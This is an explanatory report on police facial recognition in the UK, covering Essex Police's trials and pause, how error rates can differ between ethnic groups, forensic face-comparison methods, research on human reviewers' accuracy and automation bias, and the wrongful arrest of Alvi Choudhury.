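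The ten cases are too few to show how large the difference is, because they are compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They also can't show the cause. If a watchlist contains many Black people, a Black passer-by has more possible lookalikes on it, so part of the imbalance could come from the list rather than the algorithm. To separate the two, a force would need to know the demographic makeup of its watchlist. Essex Police (2026) states in a summary of the tests on its own system that it does not normally collect this data.

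### Two studies of the Essex system

Essex also commissioned a study from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past the force's own cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. At the threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. NPL's figure at the same threshold was 89%.

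The conditions in NPL's test were easier. Its volunteers walked past the cameras on bright, sunny days and were told not to look down at a phone. Their stored photographs followed the police standard for mugshots and were taken on the same day as the walk, so their faces had not aged in between. Even then, the share identified ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. The differences in conditions may explain part of the gap between the studies, and the ethics committee advised Essex to bring the two teams together to find out why their results differed. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how many listed people the system misses in Essex, because it came from the cameras that the force uses.

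Misses also make the alerts that do appear less reliable. In the previous section's crowd of a million, with 20 listed people and about three false alerts, 84% of alerts are correct if the system catches 89% of listed people, but only 75% are correct if it catches 50.7%.

The studies found that the system was better at recognising Black men than white men, although only the Cambridge study found a statistically significant difference by ethnicity. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). This raises a question of fairness between offenders, but it doesn't make an alert on a Black man less reliable. If anything, it makes the alert slightly more reliable.

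False alerts were very rare in the Cambridge study, but four of the six people whom the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth reported that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". A simple calculation supports that view, because if the error rates were equal, at least four of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. Jennings nevertheless summarises the Cambridge results as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification." The six cases don't support that claim, although they are too few to prove a disparity.

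Essex paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, the day of the third false alert that month. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit. Jennings gives the false alerts as the reason in one passage and the Cambridge findings in another, and both may have contributed.

Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026. The system has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false alert, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Before the pause, it had raised about one false alert per 650,000 faces. At that rate, scanning 353,000 faces would produce no false alerts more than half the time, so the new result can't yet show that the changes worked.

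### How a good overall rate can hide a bad one

Suppose a million people pass a camera. Group A makes up 900,000 of them, and the system gives one false alert per 100,000 faces in that group. Group B makes up the other 100,000, with one false alert per 10,000 faces. The system also gives 18 true alerts, split between the groups in proportion to their size. The last row adds the reviewer from the previous section, who passes on 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones.

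| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passing | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False alerts | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| True alerts | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Share right before review | 64% | 15% | 49% |
| Share right after review | 89% | 45% | 81% |

Group B is 10% of the crowd but gets 53% of the false alerts. Most alerts on group B are wrong, and so are most of those that pass a competent review. The system would still count as equitable by NPL's standard, which accepts a statistically significant difference between groups as long as the worst-affected group stays within the limit on false alerts. The College of Policing suggests a limit of one per 1,000 faces. The system's overall rate is one per 53,000, and group B's rate is a tenth of the limit.

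The result depends on how the true alerts divide between the groups. If half of the 18 were in group B, alerts would be right 50% of the time for A and 47% for B, so the officer would have almost equal reason to trust either. But an innocent person in group B would still be ten times as likely to trigger a false alert as one in group A. An organisation therefore needs both the false alert rate and the share of alerts that are right for each group, because either figure can look fine while the other is bad.

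### Should the reviewer take race into account?

An officer who knew these figures might trust alerts on group B less. Many people would object that he shouldn't consider race when deciding whether to stop someone.

There are practical reasons to agree. The officer would have to guess a person's group from a photograph and apply rates that are often calculated from a handful of errors. The same arithmetic can also lead him to trust alerts on group B more, rather than less, if many of the listed people in the area belong to that group. He would then be stopping individuals partly because of who else is on the list, which is hard to distinguish from racial profiling.

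But if the officer ignores the difference and nobody else deals with it, innocent people in group B will keep facing more mistaken stops. The organisation can deal with it beforehand by choosing a threshold for the group with the most false alerts and applying it to everyone. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false alerts in both groups to a tenth of their current number but catches 14 of the 20 listed people instead of 18. About 93% of alerts on group A would then be right, and 58% of those on group B, rising to 86% after review. The officer could treat every alert the same way, but the system would miss four more wanted people.

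Some of the gap remains, and a still stricter threshold may miss too many people to be worth using. The organisation could then require extra evidence before acting on any alert, or replace the algorithm. A separate threshold for each group would even out the rates more directly, but the software would have to classify each passer-by's race, and it would make mistakes in that too.

Reviewers' training should still cover any known difference in the system's accuracy between groups. The difference explains why a procedure requires more evidence than the photographs might seem to need, and reviewers may be the first to notice if mistakes start to affect one group more than others.

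### Setting the limits in advance

Bad enrolment images are easiest to stop at upload. Software can reject faces that are too small or turned too far from the camera, and it can flag old photographs. Someone should also check the picture for edits. File size is a poor substitute for these checks, as the 216-kilobyte side view showed.

The organisation should then state what it has tested, and that statement should appear with each alert. With invented figures, it might read:

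> We tested this version on adults facing the camera in daylight, with a threshold of 55 and a list of up to 2,000. The stored photographs were less than five years old. At sites like this one, about nine in ten alerts were correct. We have not tested it on side views, covered faces or children, or after dark.

Ideally the system would also check each alert against these limits and warn the reviewer when it falls outside them, for example because the stored photograph is a side view. A reviewer under time pressure shouldn't have to work that out, especially since Biometric Update reported that the police inspectorate found even some licensed users of retrospective search don't fully understand the technology.

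The statement has to expire when the software changes. Corsight changed its algorithm after the Cambridge results to reduce the difference in recognition between groups, so those results may no longer describe the version Essex uses.

The figures also have to come from the system being used. Biometric Update, citing Big Brother Watch, reported that Essex Police had once said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally, but that this number came from NPL's test of NEC's algorithm. A threshold is meaningful only for the algorithm that produces the scores. Essex Police did not comment when Computer Weekly asked why the force was relying on tests of different software.

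Even a good test of the right software may not predict how well it will work in a new place. With Essex's average list of about 2,000, NPL's rate predicts around 50 false alerts in 2.6 million faces, but the force recorded four. The Essex crowds may have been easier for the system, or some false alerts may have gone unrecorded. Washington state already requires public agencies to test face recognition in operational conditions before some uses.

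A local test has to be large enough to find errors. Before its first deployments, Essex tested the system on police officers and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45. NPL later counted 48 false positives at the same threshold. NPL's watchlist was much longer, so both results can be correct, but the small test gave the force little basis for calling the setting safe. To be 95% confident that a group's false alert rate is below one per 100,000, a force needs to scan about 300,000 faces from that group without a false alert. If the group is a tenth of the crowd, that means scanning about three million people.

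With NPL's method, a test list ten times as long as the usual one would cut the number of faces needed from the group to about 30,000, since false alerts increase in proportion to the list's length. Those faces should belong to many different people, because one person who walks past ten times tends to trigger the same mistake again.

If an alert falls outside the tested conditions and no better photograph or other evidence is available, the reviewer should not stop the person.

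This rule is hardest to apply when a child is missing, because the police may have only one usable picture and ignoring a correct alert could leave the child in danger. A commander could approve an exception before the deployment, so that the alert appears with a warning that the picture is a side view and the match is untested. An officer could then approach the child and ask whether they are all right, without treating the match as proof of identity.

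## Comparing two faces, and how well people do it

When an alert falls within the conditions the organisation tested, the reviewer still has to compare the two faces. Most people look back and forth between the pictures until they get an impression. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed US forensic standard, does not count an impression of the whole face as a method. Trained examiners follow a slower procedure and score much better than other people on tests, though the procedure may not be the reason.

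### How examiners work

Examiners compare faces feature by feature, a method called morphological analysis. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidance for the field, and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes both recommend this method, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Examiners follow a standard list that starts with the whole face, then covers parts such as the nose, ears and mouth, then details such as nostrils and ear lobes. The list also includes scars, marks and tattoos. For each item, the examiner looks at shape, symmetry, position and relative size.

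OSAC advises against labels such as "round face" or "Roman nose", because observers apply them differently. It also rules out identifying people by measuring their faces in photographs, since the results change with the lens, the distance and the angle of the head. Examiners may lay one image over another, but only as an aid and only if both pictures were taken from the same viewpoint.

The work has four stages: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In *Forensic Facial Image Comparison*, Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues (2026) describe how six examiners at three border and immigration agencies worked through the same test case. The examiners had a reference photograph and two sets of questioned photographs, one of the same person and one of somebody else. The organisers had reduced most of the images to 200 by 250 pixels.

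An examiner first studies each image alone and decides whether it is good enough to compare. He notes the lighting, the angle, the expression, anything that covers the face, and which features he can see. If he can't make out enough of them, he stops.

The examiner should finish analysing the probe image before looking at the enrolment image. Someone who has just seen a crooked nose in a clear photograph can easily think they see the same nose in a blurred one. One agency had already used the reference photograph in a comparison when its examiners began to analyse the second set of questioned images, which Dutot and colleagues list as a possible source of bias.

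Next, the examiner puts the images side by side, rates each feature as similar, different, inconclusive or not visible, and then must explain the differences. In the same-person comparison, three of the six examiners thought the neck was broader in the questioned images. They put this down to age and gave it little weight. Three also rated the facial marks as different, but gave that almost no weight because the images were so poor.

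They were right to do so, but an examiner who is free to explain differences can explain away any of them. His notes on the images help prevent this, because the explanation should rest on something he recorded before he started comparing. For example, if he noted that the photographs were taken years apart, a thicker neck is weak evidence of a different person. But he can't blame the camera for a difference in the shape of the nose if he noted that both images show it clearly from the same angle.

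Similarities need the same scrutiny, since many unrelated people share a general face shape. The Met's policy on retrospective searches requires users to write down which features look similar. An examiner also records the differences, so a colleague can check whether he accounted for them.

Examiners report their conclusion on a scale. All three agencies used one from −3 (strongest support for different people) to +3 (strongest support for the same person), with 0 for inconclusive. All six examiners gave +2 for the matching set and −2 for the other. But +2 meant "moderate" support at two agencies and "strong" support at the third, so an investigator who receives a conclusion needs to see the scale too.

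Finally, somebody else checks the result. In the test case, two examiners at each agency did the whole comparison independently. Agencies also try to keep details of the investigation from the examiners, though one agency lacked the staff to do this fully.

Six examiners and two comparisons are far too few to measure accuracy, but the exercise is useful evidence that examiners can disagree about single features and still reach the same conclusion. The procedure has less evidence behind it than its formality suggests. Dutot and colleagues note that few validation studies have been published, and OSAC bases its recommendation mainly on practitioners' experience.

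### What survives in a poor image

In both comparisons, all six examiners agreed about the eyebrows, nose, ears, mouth, chin and jawline. They disagreed about the forehead and facial marks in both, about the eyes and neck in one, and about the hair in the other. Low resolution seems to obscure fine details much more than large structures. Examiners gave hair little weight, and one agency ignored its colour and texture because it considered them unreliable.

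The features still visible in a blurred image are often ones that many people share. When the examiners later saw sharper versions of the test images, they agreed that only clear details such as facial marks could have raised their conclusion to the top of the scale. A reviewer with a blurred CCTV still may reasonably conclude that the suspect could be the man in the custody photograph, but can seldom conclude much more.

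Using the feature list does not make up for poor images. Bacci, Davimes and colleagues (2021) tested FISWG's list on a South African collection of faces and found that poor resolution, an unfavourable camera angle, colour and lighting all affected accuracy.

### What a quick check leaves out

OSAC distinguishes three levels of comparison. An assessment is a quick look, often in real time, as at a border. A review is more careful and usually produces a lead for investigators. An examination is the most rigorous and supports testimony in court. By these definitions, a guard or an officer in a control van makes an assessment, and someone checking a candidate list should be doing a review.

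People making an assessment often keep no written record, and a second person rarely verifies their work. They also have little time to study the probe image separately or explain differences, whereas an examiner's casework can take days or weeks.

A reviewer who has only a minute for a live alert can still follow the most useful parts of the procedure. He can look at the probe image first and decide which features it shows. Then he can compare those features in the two images and ask whether the lighting, the angle or the age of the photograph explains each difference. If the probe image shows only a hairline and a jaw, he should report that he can't tell whether the faces match.

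### How accurate people are

People can recognise friends even in bad photographs, which probably makes comparing strangers seem easier than it is. With strangers, people make errors up to 20% of the time even when the photographs are good and have similar lighting, pose and expression, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. They do worse under time pressure, and during a long session they get worse at noticing that two images show different people.

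People still make mistakes when they see the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists like those from a retrospective search. They used real Australian passport photographs and software from Cognitec. British police use a later Cognitec algorithm to search the Police National Database. Each participant saw a passport applicant's photograph above eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million. In half of the lists, one of the eight was an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adult applicants, it had been taken almost ten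 years earlier on average. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or say it wasn't there.

Passport officers were right 48.1% of the time, although they checked about 60 such lists a day at work. Untrained people scored 47.6%. A participant who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%, but were still wrong on nearly a third of the lists.

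The time limit was probably not the main problem. In an earlier experiment without one, students spent about ten seconds on each list and got 45% right for adults and 39% right for children aged 6 to 13.

The examiners missed the right face about as often as everyone else, but they chose a wrong face less often. That is especially valuable when reviewing alerts, because choosing a wrong face can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

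Real work differs from the test in ways that could make people less accurate. In the test, the applicant appeared in half of the lists, but by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. In laboratory tests, people who rarely see a mismatch miss more of them. Reviewers using a good live system have the same difficulty, because they may see one false alert among a hundred true ones.

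### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms on the same test

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave people and software the same 20 pairs of faces, chosen to be hard for both. Participants rated each pair from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person). Specialists and fingerprint examiners had three months and could use their normal tools, while students did the test in one session.

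The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen pair of different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Who took the test | Number | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Staff trained to do faster comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
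| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Algorithms from 2017 | 2 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

Super-recognisers are people with an unusually strong natural ability to recognise faces. The differences between them and the two groups of trained face specialists were not statistically significant. Extra time may explain some of the specialists' lead over the students, but it can't explain all of it, because the fingerprint examiners had the same three months and scored only 0.76.

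An organisation can tell little from a person's job title about how well they compare faces. Every specialist group included at least one participant who scored below the typical student, and the best algorithm did better than 73% of the specialists. Today's algorithms are probably better still, so organisations can't justify human review by assuming that people are generally better at comparing faces. A reviewer is useful only if they catch some of the software's mistakes.

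More recent research supports the advantage of super-recognisers. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, they scored 97% on a test of difficult pairs, compared with 90% for examiners and 82% for students. Even the super-recognisers got about a quarter of the candidate lists wrong, scoring 76% compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. There were only seven super-recognisers, and their lead over the examiners could be due to chance.

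### Training and selection

Short training seems to change accuracy very little. The passport officers in the candidate-list test had received a little training but did no better than untrained people. Their years of service made no measurable difference either. White and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some recommended training methods did not improve accuracy.

A short course can still teach reviewers to check image quality, write down differences and admit that a comparison is inconclusive, but an organisation shouldn't assume that it has made them better at telling lookalikes apart. Feedback is more promising. In some studies, people improved when they worked in groups or were told whether their decisions were right, though shop guards often don't get that feedback.

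Examiners receive much more training and mentoring, but nobody knows how much of their advantage comes from it. People who are naturally good with faces may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. Examiners keep some of their advantage when they have only a short time to look, but it is clearest when they have longer. Identity Week's *Study humans still trump machines on face recognition* reported on a study in which 27 examiners had two or 30 seconds per pair. On the tests closest to their daily work, their error rate was 7%, compared with about 15% for students.

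Selecting people for ability improves results more reliably. Passport staff in the candidate-list test scored from 20% to 85%, so an office could do better by giving the job to its best performers. The selection test should use close lookalikes chosen by software. Some of the tests in *Selecting police super-recognisers* did this, and the officers still outperformed other people.

An organisation should also be wary of the label "super-recogniser". *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) found that researchers define and identify super-recognisers inconsistently. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that super-recognisers' answers clustered towards high confidence, while forensic examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more. If a super-recogniser is certain about a match, the investigator should ask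 how often that person has been right when certain.

### Why the reviewer gets the hardest pairs

Human and machine errors are correlated. Blur and bad angles hide the same features from people and software, and two strangers who look alike to the software will often look alike to a person. Before a reviewer sees an alert, the software has already discarded almost all the easy pairs.

White and colleagues found signs of this in the candidate-list test. Ageing makes it harder to recognise the right person, but it can't explain why participants did so badly when that person wasn't on the list. They concluded that faces picked by software from millions of photographs are easier to mistake for the applicant than those earlier researchers picked by hand from small collections.

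Participants did slightly better on lists for non-white applicants (52%) than for white ones (48%), although people usually find it harder to compare faces from an ethnic group other than their own. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment and couldn't confirm the explanation.

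Because of this selection, an ordinary test can badly overstate how much a reviewer will help. Suppose a reviewer rejects 99% of ordinary pairs of strangers but only 60% of lookalikes. He will reject 97% of the stranger pairs on a test where one in 20 is a lookalike, but only 60% of the false alerts at work if all of them are lookalikes.

The earlier example had 18 true alerts and 100 false ones. If the reviewer forwards 90% of the true alerts, only 29% of all the alerts he forwards will be right, compared with the 84% his test result suggests.

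People and face recognition software make only some of the same errors, so a reviewer can help, but only when he can see something that the algorithm got wrong. For example, he may notice a scar or an edited image that the software handles badly. The software may also distinguish two faces that look almost identical to a person.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. A retrospective facial recognition search had matched CCTV footage of the burglar with a custody photograph of Choudhury. Officers handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. He said he had never been to Milton Keynes.

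Thames Valley Police, who were investigating the burglary, denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the arrest was based on the officers' "own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage. According to Liberty Investigates, the force also relied on this assessment when it ruled out racial profiling. But the force had told Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest.

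Both explanations can be true. The software may have picked the wrong man because it was worse at distinguishing Asian faces, and the officers may then have accepted the resemblance. In that case, they made their own assessment but repeated the software's mistake.

Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips, different eyes and no beard. He thought only the curly hair was similar. An examiner would not weigh these differences equally. The burglar could have grown a beard since, and lighting can change how skin looks. The nose and lips would matter more if the footage showed them clearly, and the curly hair would count for very little.

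This is Choudhury's own account, and the spokesperson did not name any feature the officers had compared. Without a record of which features they compared, nobody outside the force can tell whether the officers explained these differences badly or never looked for them.

The age of the stored photograph may have made the mistake more likely. Police had taken it in 2021, when Choudhury was about 21, after wrongly arresting him over an incident in which he had been attacked. A man who looked 18 on CCTV may have looked more like that photograph than like Choudhury in 2026. The officers at his door had better evidence than the search used, because they could see how he looked at the time.

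Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him told him that, after looking at the footage and his picture, they knew he wasn't the suspect. If that is right, an ordinary officer could see the mistake without specialist equipment, but the comparison that revealed it took place after he had spent hours in custody.

The force may also have had better reviewers available. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who set up its super-recogniser unit, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley had about 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them. Neville trains super-recognisers, so he has an interest in forces using them more, but it is still fair to ask whether Thames Valley should have consulted them. In October 2026 Choudhury was claiming damages from Thames Valley and the Hampshire force that made the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition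 rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

### When people and algorithms do better together

Capable people and a good algorithm can be more accurate together than either is alone. In the 2018 test, Phillips and colleagues put each examiner's ratings and the best algorithm's scores on the same scale and averaged them. This raised the examiners' median AUC from 0.93 to 1.0, compared with 0.96 for the algorithm alone. Combining an examiner with the algorithm also worked better than combining two examiners. Adding the weakest algorithm did not help.

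Averaging works because people and software make some different mistakes. Suppose an examiner gives +1, leaning slightly towards a match, but the algorithm's score corresponds to −2.6. The average is −0.8, which leans towards the faces belonging to different people. If both give a lookalike a strongly positive score, the average will be wrong too.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025, *Unlocking the power of partnership*) worked out when this kind of combination helps, using ratings that 73 people, from students to examiners, had given to 84 pairs of faces. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947, and people gained most from being paired with it when their own accuracy was close to that. Someone with an AUC as low as about 0.855 could still improve the combined result, but most people below that level made it worse.

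When the researchers paired everyone with the algorithm, the average rose to 0.962. But about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874. When they paired the algorithm only with people of similar enough ability and otherwise used its answer alone, the average was 0.969 and no result was worse than the algorithm's own.

On the 20 pairs from the 2018 test, indiscriminate pairing averaged 0.944, lower than the algorithm alone (0.958), while selective pairing averaged 0.975. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured the improvement on the same data.

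The people in these studies rated each pair without knowing the algorithm's answer, and a formula combined the two judgements. The researchers also knew how accurate each person was. A guard who receives an alert already knows the software found a match, which can sway him. He usually has to answer yes or no, and his employer may never have tested his accuracy.

The pairs in the tests also differed from those a reviewer sees after an alert. Both tests contained a substantial share of same-person and different-person pairs, so the algorithm's score could help separate them. A system raises an alert only when the score is above the threshold, which already uses much of the information in the score. Averaging the reviewer's rating with that score would probably help less than it did in the tests.

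A force could still use independent ratings for retrospective searches, where it often has more time. In the 2018 test, the median AUC reached 1.0 when Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four examiners or three super-recognisers. That result came from only 20 pairs, and real lookalikes would fool several reviewers at once more often than it suggests. But an investigator could send the CCTV still and the custody photograph to three proven reviewers, without the score or case details, and get their separate ratings before any arrest.

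## How the system's answer sways the reviewer

The people whose ratings improved an algorithm's results judged each pair of faces without knowing the software's answer. But a guard or officer who receives an alert always knows it, even if the screen hides the score, because the alert appears only when the software has found two faces alike.

### Why reviewers go along with an alert

An alert leads the reviewer to expect a match and look for features that support it, and two faces chosen for their likeness will have plenty of those. The effect can be larger when the faces are hard to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that an algorithm's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked.

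A score strengthens the expectation because it looks like a measure of certainty. It can also lead the reviewer to count the same evidence twice. He thinks the faces look alike, sees a high score and feels that two sources agree, but the score is high because the faces look alike.

Reviewers also come to trust a system that is usually right. When only 0.6% of alerts are false, as in the Met's 2026 log, an officer who accepted every alert without checking it would be right more than 99 times in 100. Agreeing becomes a habit, and it leads to errors only on the false alerts, which the review is meant to catch. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people trusted a simulated face recognition system more after they had used it.

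Time matters as well, because the system's answer is ready at once and a proper comparison takes effort.

Finally, a reviewer can face worse consequences for rejecting an alert than for accepting it. If he rejects an alert on a wanted man who then commits another crime, others may be able to see from the log who rejected it. If he accepts a false alert, a colleague on the street usually corrects the mistake, and the reviewer may hear no more about it. Rejecting can also be more work, since the Met's policy on retrospective searches suggests a second opinion only before a rejection.

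### Experiments with the machine's answer on screen

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann showed students 210 pairs of faces, including 15 pairs that showed different people. Each pair carried a label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. They told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels. They told another group of 30 that most labels were right and to check each pair carefully. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

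| | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Told to ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Told to check labels, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Told to check labels, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The last row is closest to the review of a false alert. Without an answer from the system, students spotted 69% of the pairs that showed different people. When the system wrongly labelled these pairs "same", they spotted 48%. Asking people to check the system's answer did not stop them from following it, and the labels affected this group more than the group that tried to ignore them.

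A third group of 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the test, and at the start the screen showed them after each answer whether they were right. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on same-person pairs was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, and accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 points lower. This fits the idea that people come to trust a system that has been right so far. But each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, so the 39-point figure is based on 30 answers.

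Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found a smaller effect in a larger test. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, and analysed the answers of the 343 who had passed a check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw no label, while the others saw "same person" or "different people" and were told that the label came from a computer or from a human. When the pair showed two different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same 25% of the time if the label was "same person" and 17% if it was "different people". Overall accuracy hardly changed, because a "same person" label also helped people accept true matches.

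The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers wanted before they answered "same", but had no clear effect on how well they could tell the faces apart. This suggests the volunteers were still looking at the faces, so telling them to pay more attention would probably not have removed the bias.

The change still makes a reviewer's approval less informative. Volunteers without labels answered "same" for 70% of true matches and 19% of pairs showing different people, so that answer multiplied the odds of a match by about 3.7. Volunteers who saw a "same" label gave that answer for 72% and 25%, which multiplied the odds by only 2.9. If 18 of 118 alerts (15%) are right, as in the earlier example, then 40% of the alerts a reviewer approves without labels would be right, compared with 34% of those a reviewer approves after seeing a "same" label. Some of that gap may be chance, since the volunteers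 without labels were a separate group.

### What people do with a good system's advice

Real systems are right far more often than those labels were. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which participants got help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. Most participants improved, but on average they did far worse than the system would have done alone. They missed its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was.

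Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied how people change their answers after seeing a system's answer. The 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether the faces matched. They then saw the system's answer and gave a final answer of their own. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, and participants knew its success rate.

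People's accuracy rose from 65% to 79% after they saw the system's answer, but always copying the system would have scored 92%. For someone reviewing alerts, overall accuracy matters less than what happens when the system is wrong. On the six pairs it got wrong, people did worse after seeing its answer because many abandoned their own correct one.

People were much more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were less sure of their own. When the system was wrong, they switched in 33% of the cases where they had been guessing, 15% where they had thought they were probably right, and 7% where they had felt definite. The figures were almost the same when the system was right, at 30%, 16% and 7%. Being confident seems to have made people less likely to switch, but it did little to help them reject wrong answers in particular. They couldn't look at the faces again, so a reviewer who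 can reopen the pictures might do better.

Time pressure had a modest effect. First answers were right about 68% of the time when people had ten seconds to view the faces and 63% when they had two. When the system was wrong, its advice cut the number of correct answers by 31% with ten seconds and 44% with two. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only two system errors per condition, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

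### Scores, rankings and a suspect's past

A candidate list usually ranks the faces and may show a score and some background on each person. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of scores and background by assigning them at random. They showed 149 people a picture of a robber beside three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the military.

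People thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, rating him 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.2 for the one with the lowest score. But the scores didn't affect whom people identified, since each candidate got about a third of the choices.

Background information had more influence. Of the 84 people who picked someone in that task, 51% chose the man with similar past crimes. Another 26% chose the man who had been in prison at the time and so could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the date.

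All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the background task were Black. The difference in results could come from the faces, so it doesn't prove that background sways people more than scores do. The participants were members of the public, but professionals can be swayed too. Stewart and Kukucka cite an earlier study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own past judgements after they heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

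Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the layout of the Italian police system, which always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. They tested 180 people in nine groups of 20. Some groups saw no percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them. The percentages made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

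The groups were small, however, and one pattern deserves a larger test. When the right person was not on the list and candidates appeared one at a time, people wrongly picked someone 24% of the time without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when they saw percentages but were told to ignore them. When several faces appeared in a grid, the figures were 31%, 30% and 22%. The test of whether the effect of percentages depended on the layout narrowly missed statistical significance.

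The best argument for showing scores comes from Mueller and colleagues. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which were of different people, along with answers from a real algorithm that got every pair right. One group saw the algorithm's score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved about equally, but people who saw the score changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold. People without the score grew more confident about borderline and clear pairs alike, and leaned further towards "match".

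Hiding the score may not be the cause of that lean, since a third group, who saw nothing from the algorithm, leaned towards "match" about as much. Because the algorithm made no mistakes, the experiment can't show whether a score helps anyone catch a false match.

### When mistakes are rare, and when they are constant

In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller and colleagues cite, participants missed about 25% of mismatches (pairs showing different people) when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

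A more accurate system can therefore make its reviewers less useful. If six of 1,000 alerts are false and reviewers miss half of those six, officers approach three people by mistake. Reviewers might miss only one or two of the six if false alerts were common enough to keep them attentive, but then there would be far more than six to catch. The more accurate system is still safer, but the review contributes little to its low error count.

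When most alerts are wrong, reviewers can fall into the opposite failure of dismissing them all. In the example where 15% of alerts are right, a guard who ignores every alert is right about 85% of them but lets in every banned customer. He may have checked each one carefully at first and stopped after apologizing to twenty wrongly flagged customers.

Automatic passport gates create the same temptation, although they call an officer when they find a mismatch rather than a match. Fysh and Bindemann cite an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that gates would reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers and accept one impostor in 1,000. If 10,000 travellers included five impostors, the gates would stop all five and at least 500 genuine travellers, so about 99% of the people stopped would be genuine. Howard and colleagues warn that officers may get into the habit of explaining such rejections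 away.

The organisation has to reduce the number of false alerts, usually with a stricter threshold or better images, because telling staff to take every alert seriously won't work for long.

### When the second reviewer follows the first

An organisation worried about one reviewer's bias may add a second reviewer. The EU's AI Act will require two people to verify some matches separately. The second person helps more if they really judge for themselves.

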